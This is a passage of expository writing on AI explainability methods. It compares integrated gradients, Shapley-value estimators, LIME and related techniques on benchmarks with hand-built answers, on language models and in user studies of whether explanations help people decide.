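A more direct test compares attributions with an answer that researchers have built into the network. Designing the training data does not guarantee which features the network will use. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on images in which objects in the centre and objects at the edge both mattered for the label, but it reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge. A test that assumed it used both would have penalised a correct attribution, so they set the weights by hand.

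Their main network counts the pixels of several colours and reports the most common one. Every pixel in a coloured patch matters equally, and the background doesn't matter. A method passes if its score, which penalises both missed and wrongly highlighted pixels, is at least 0.5 out of 1.

Integrated gradients failed with the usual black baseline but passed when the baseline was the actual background colour, which differs from black by only 20 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Background pixels get exactly zero credit when the baseline matches their colour, but they can receive credit when it is black. Researchers can't look up the correct baseline for a real photograph.

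Deep SHAP passed when the team ignored the signs of its attributions, but failed when they checked positive and negative contributions separately. Since Deep SHAP solves separate games for parts of a network, the failure is evidence against the algorithm rather than the Shapley value. Three methods that don't rest on a uniqueness theorem, including the popular Grad-CAM, passed the test for positive contributions, the only kind they show. The team made allowances for these methods' blurrier maps. LIME passed or failed depending on which software divided the image into segments.

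In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small networks that each isolate one kind of behaviour. The table shows the average squared error for three of them, where lower is better. "Shapley sampling" averages over randomly drawn orders of features.

| Method | Features that cancel out | Interacting features | Logical AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
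| DeepLIFT | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gradient times input | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.094 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.010 |
| LIME | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.064 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.355 |

No method is best in every case. Integrated gradients outperformed DeepLIFT on only one of the hand-built networks, where a software bug spoiled DeepLIFT's result. This benchmark can't detect DeepLIFT's violation of implementation invariance, because it has only one hand-built network for each function.

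The column on cancelling features shows how two correct calculations can differ. Suppose a normal temperature lowers a patient's predicted risk by 10 points, but taking a fever drug cancels this effect. For a patient with both, the Shapley values are −5 for the temperature and +5 for the drug. Integrated gradients gives both features zero in the hand-built network, because cancelling features switch off the relevant part of the network. Both answers add up to the correct total of zero, but only the Shapley values show that the two features cancel, which a doctor might well want to know.

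The built-in answers also favor some explanation methods over others. Lee and colleagues derived theirs by resetting features to a baseline, usually zero. Zhang and colleagues designed their network so that all relevant pixels matter equally, in line with the symmetry axiom. A method that measures something else will score badly even if the software computes it perfectly.

Researchers can also plant a shortcut and see whether attributions reveal it. Lee and colleagues placed shapes and dinosaurs on textured backgrounds. In one set of images the background was unrelated to the label, and in the other certain objects usually appeared on certain backgrounds. For convolutional networks, integrated gradients placed 95% of the attribution inside the object when the background was uninformative and 53% when it was informative. A developer comparing the two networks would notice the shortcut. DeepLIFT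 and gradient times input revealed it just as well.

For vision transformers, a newer type of image network, the figures for integrated gradients were 68% and 49%. A developer who sees only the 68% can't easily tell whether the network uses the background a little or the method misplaced some of the attribution. These networks learned their weights from data, so Lee and colleagues couldn't tell for certain either.

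### Estimates of Shapley values

The uniqueness theorem applies to exact Shapley values, but most users see estimates. KernelSHAP, for example, evaluates only a sample of the coalitions, then computes the attributions that fit this sample as closely as possible while adding up to the correct total.

KernelSHAP can give wrong attributions when it samples only some combinations of inputs. Suppose the credit score is $10a + 20b + 20ab$, where $a$ is the job, $b$ is the savings, and a third input $c$ has no effect. The exact Shapley values are 20, 30 and 0. If KernelSHAP samples only the job alone, worth 10, and the savings alone, worth 20, it can fit both samples perfectly by giving 10 to the job and 20 to the savings. The attributions must add up to 50, so the remaining 20 points go to $c$.

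If KernelSHAP also samples the complement of each coalition (savings with $c$, worth 20, and job with $c$, worth 10), the best fit is exactly 20, 30 and 0. The SHAP library uses this method, called paired sampling. With many features, it reduces the error but doesn't remove it.

Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, changed how KernelSHAP chooses coalitions. The original favours very small and very large ones, while their version, Leverage SHAP, makes every size equally likely. In their experiments, its error was roughly half that of the SHAP library's KernelSHAP. They also proved an error bound for which the number of model evaluations needed grows only slightly faster than the number of features. No such bound existed for KernelSHAP when they first submitted their paper, but later work has supplied one.

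Poor estimates probably explain much of KernelSHAP's bad performance in *XAI-Units*. KernelSHAP and Shapley sampling estimate the same quantity, but KernelSHAP's error was 0.470 for cancelling features and 0.355 for logical AND, while Shapley sampling's was 0.055 and 0.010. Someone who saw only the KernelSHAP results might have blamed the Shapley value for a fault of the algorithm. Not every error in the table comes from sampling, though, because exact Shapley values split the effect of an interaction between the features involved and so need not match the answer that integrated gradients reproduced exactly on interacting features.

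In other cases, sampling is a minor concern. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) examined 435 pairs of features to see how often their order is unstable.

| Source of variation | Unstable pairs |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP with 50 background samples | 11% |
| KernelSHAP with 200 background samples | 4% |
| Switching between 20 trained networks | 87% |

Background samples are the inputs that supply values for missing features. Using four times as many made the rankings more stable, but the rankings depended far more on the choice of network. Two networks can have different rankings that are both correct, since the networks may use different features. Estimating a ranking more accurately therefore doesn't correct the mistake of treating one network's ranking as a fact about the world.

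*φ-Table* (2025) reports a similar result for rankings that summarise a whole dataset. The top features hardly changed when the ranking used 50, 100 or 300 cases instead of up to 600.

### Language models

Integrated gradients needs a baseline, an input that represents missing information, and this is hard to choose for text. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a list of numbers. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that ordinary language models, which predict the next token from the previous ones, have no meaningful baseline because they never learned to treat a row of zeros or a padding token as missing information. The paper's own model learned to fill in hidden tokens during training, so the symbol for a hidden token is a natural baseline.

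To test attributions to text, Lee and colleagues trained a small Llama model to give one fixed response whenever a prompt contained a certain trigger word. An accurate attribution should fall entirely on that word and so score 1.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 1.000 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.367 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.135 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.040 |

Feature ablation replaces one token at a time with a space and credits that token with the resulting drop in the model's output. In the credit example, this rule violated completeness because it counted the bonus twice. Here it gave a perfect answer because the response depended on a single word, so there was no bonus to divide.

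Sampling error alone can't explain why Shapley sampling did worse. If the other words never affected the output, they would add nothing in any order, so even a tiny sample would give them zero. Feature ablation's perfect score indicates that removing any one of them from the full prompt made no difference, so the model must have reacted to them when several words were missing at once. The Shapley calculation includes such prompts, but they reveal little about why the model responded to the original prompt. KernelSHAP's much lower score suggests that it also estimated the Shapley values poorly, although the team tested Shapley sampling on only 100 prompts and the other methods on 1,000.

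Lee and colleagues attribute the poor results of integrated gradients to its straight path, which passes through points between tokens that don't correspond to any text. They also tested a model that responded to the trigger less reliably, and all five methods scored below 0.1 on it.

Integrated gradients has done better at other tasks. *GrAInS* (2025) uses attributions to choose the tokens from which it computes a *steering vector*, a list of numbers that changes a model's behaviour when added to its internal activations. Integrated gradients gave the most reliable attributions of the gradient methods tested, both for language models and for models that also process images. This result is compatible with the trigger test because the task was different and *GrAInS* did not compare integrated gradients with feature ablation.

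Researchers also attribute a model's output to its internal parts. The MIB benchmark tests these attributions by keeping only the highest-ranked parts working normally and giving the others the activations they would have had for a different prompt. The score depends on how strongly the model still prefers its original answer as the number of parts working normally varies.

*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) trains its attributions directly on this task. At each step, the method picks a random number of parts to keep, replaces the activations of the rest, and adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its answer. It leads the public ranking with an average of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up, and it clearly beat a tuned version of integrated gradients in the team's own tests. After a single training step, its expected scores are equivalent to a form of integrated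 gradients, so the advantage comes from further training on the task.

On another measure, which rewards finding a small set of parts that preserves the answer, integrated gradients was close behind or ahead, depending on which kind of part the team examined. Arora's team note that their method isn't bound by the impossibility theorem for complete and linear attributions. Their method optimises almost exactly what the benchmark measures, so we should expect it to score highest on that benchmark. That result doesn't show that the method would be better for other purposes, but someone with a task this specific has little reason to choose a method by its axioms.

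Comparisons of this kind are fair only if all the methods explain the same output. A method that explains a probability and one that explains its log-odds can disagree even when both are accurate. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) therefore fixes which output the methods explain for each model it tests.

### Do attributions help people decide?

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews user studies from before 2025 and reports mixed results. Some found that explanations made people rely on an AI system whether or not it was right, while others found that explanations reduced overreliance and improved decisions. Morrison and colleagues reported that incorrect explanations made people, especially non-experts, worse at identifying birds. Colin and colleagues found no clear link between the measured accuracy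 of heatmaps and how well people could predict an image classifier's outputs.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), the most relevant recent study, compares eight versions of the Shapley value that differ in how they represent missing features. In the experiment, 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, decided whether cases were risky. They completed 3,735 reviews of financial, medical and census data and of real transactions, sometimes with an explanation from one of the eight versions and sometimes without one. Several of the researchers work at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company.

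The table shows five of them. The accuracy and confidence figures are odds ratios relative to no explanation, so 1 means no effect. The clarity figures are relative to the average explanation. Lower scores are better in the deletion test.

| Version | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity | Deletion test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline of zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| Baseline of average values | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 | 0.19 |
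| Marginal, features drawn together | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 | 0.16 |
| Marginal, features drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 | 0.16 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 | 0.16 |

None of the eight versions reliably made decisions more accurate, but the estimates are imprecise. For the most promising version, the data are consistent with anything from about 20% lower odds of a correct decision to about 70% higher, so the study doesn't rule out a moderate benefit. Only some versions, such as the conditional one, clearly made people more confident in their decisions, although the paper's abstract states that explanations consistently increased confidence.

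Poor estimates are unlikely to be the main reason accuracy didn't improve. The team trained a network to predict Shapley values so that it could produce explanations quickly. The network's top feature matched that of a careful KernelSHAP calculation 90% of the time with a baseline of zero and 63% of the time with the conditional version, but accuracy didn't improve with either.

The attributions may instead have been poorly suited to the task. Participants had to judge whether a transaction was fraudulent, while Shapley values explain why the model gave it a certain score. If the score is wrong, a correct explanation of how the model reached it may not reveal the mistake. People decided correctly less often the further the model's score was from the truth, and this was the only factor in the team's main results with a clear effect on their accuracy.

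The study also gives a reason to distrust deletion tests as a guide to usefulness. The version with a baseline of zero did best in the deletion test, but people found it the least clear of all eight. None of the standard measures predicted higher clarity or confidence. Explanations that concentrated on a few features were associated with lower confidence, although designers often assume they are easier to read.

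To isolate how readers use an explanation, Baer and colleagues showed 200 people random-looking curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. A short segment of each curve contained either a peak or a valley, which determined its class. A heatmap marked this segment, with accuracy that varied by group. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the AI's decision for 20 new curves.

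| Share of the heatmap in the right place | Correct predictions | People who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50%. Accurate heatmaps helped people predict the AI when they had no other information, which is one of the clearest positive results so far. But improving the heatmap from 55% to 70% made no meaningful difference, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. A developer who raises a method's score on some accuracy measure may therefore not help users.

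Even with perfect heatmaps, some people predicted well while others did little better than chance, and most could not name the pattern. Estimation error can't explain these results, because the team built the heatmaps from the known answer instead of computing them with SHAP or another method. The curves were noisy, so even someone who knew the rule might have made mistakes, but noise doesn't explain why so many people failed to find the rule. A heatmap shows readers where to look, but they still have to work out the pattern themselves.

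People were also poor judges of their own understanding. Unless the heatmaps were fully correct, people's ratings of the explanations were unrelated to how well they predicted the AI. A company that asks customers whether an explanation helped may learn little about whether they understood it.

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) reports a more tentative positive result. Experts could see and correct the concepts a model had detected in its input. Those who also saw heatmaps of the important areas decided correctly 81.7% of the time, compared with 75% for those who didn't. The study was too small for the difference to be statistically significant.

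*The explanation dialogues* (2025) asked experts what explanations should provide under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Some found the SHAP plots confusing, and two thought they might mislead people. Others expected the plots to help customers contest a decision, even customers who didn't fully understand the plots, by showing them where to inquire further. A SHAP plot only has to lead to a useful question to serve that purpose, which is a much lower standard than helping an analyst catch the model's mistakes.
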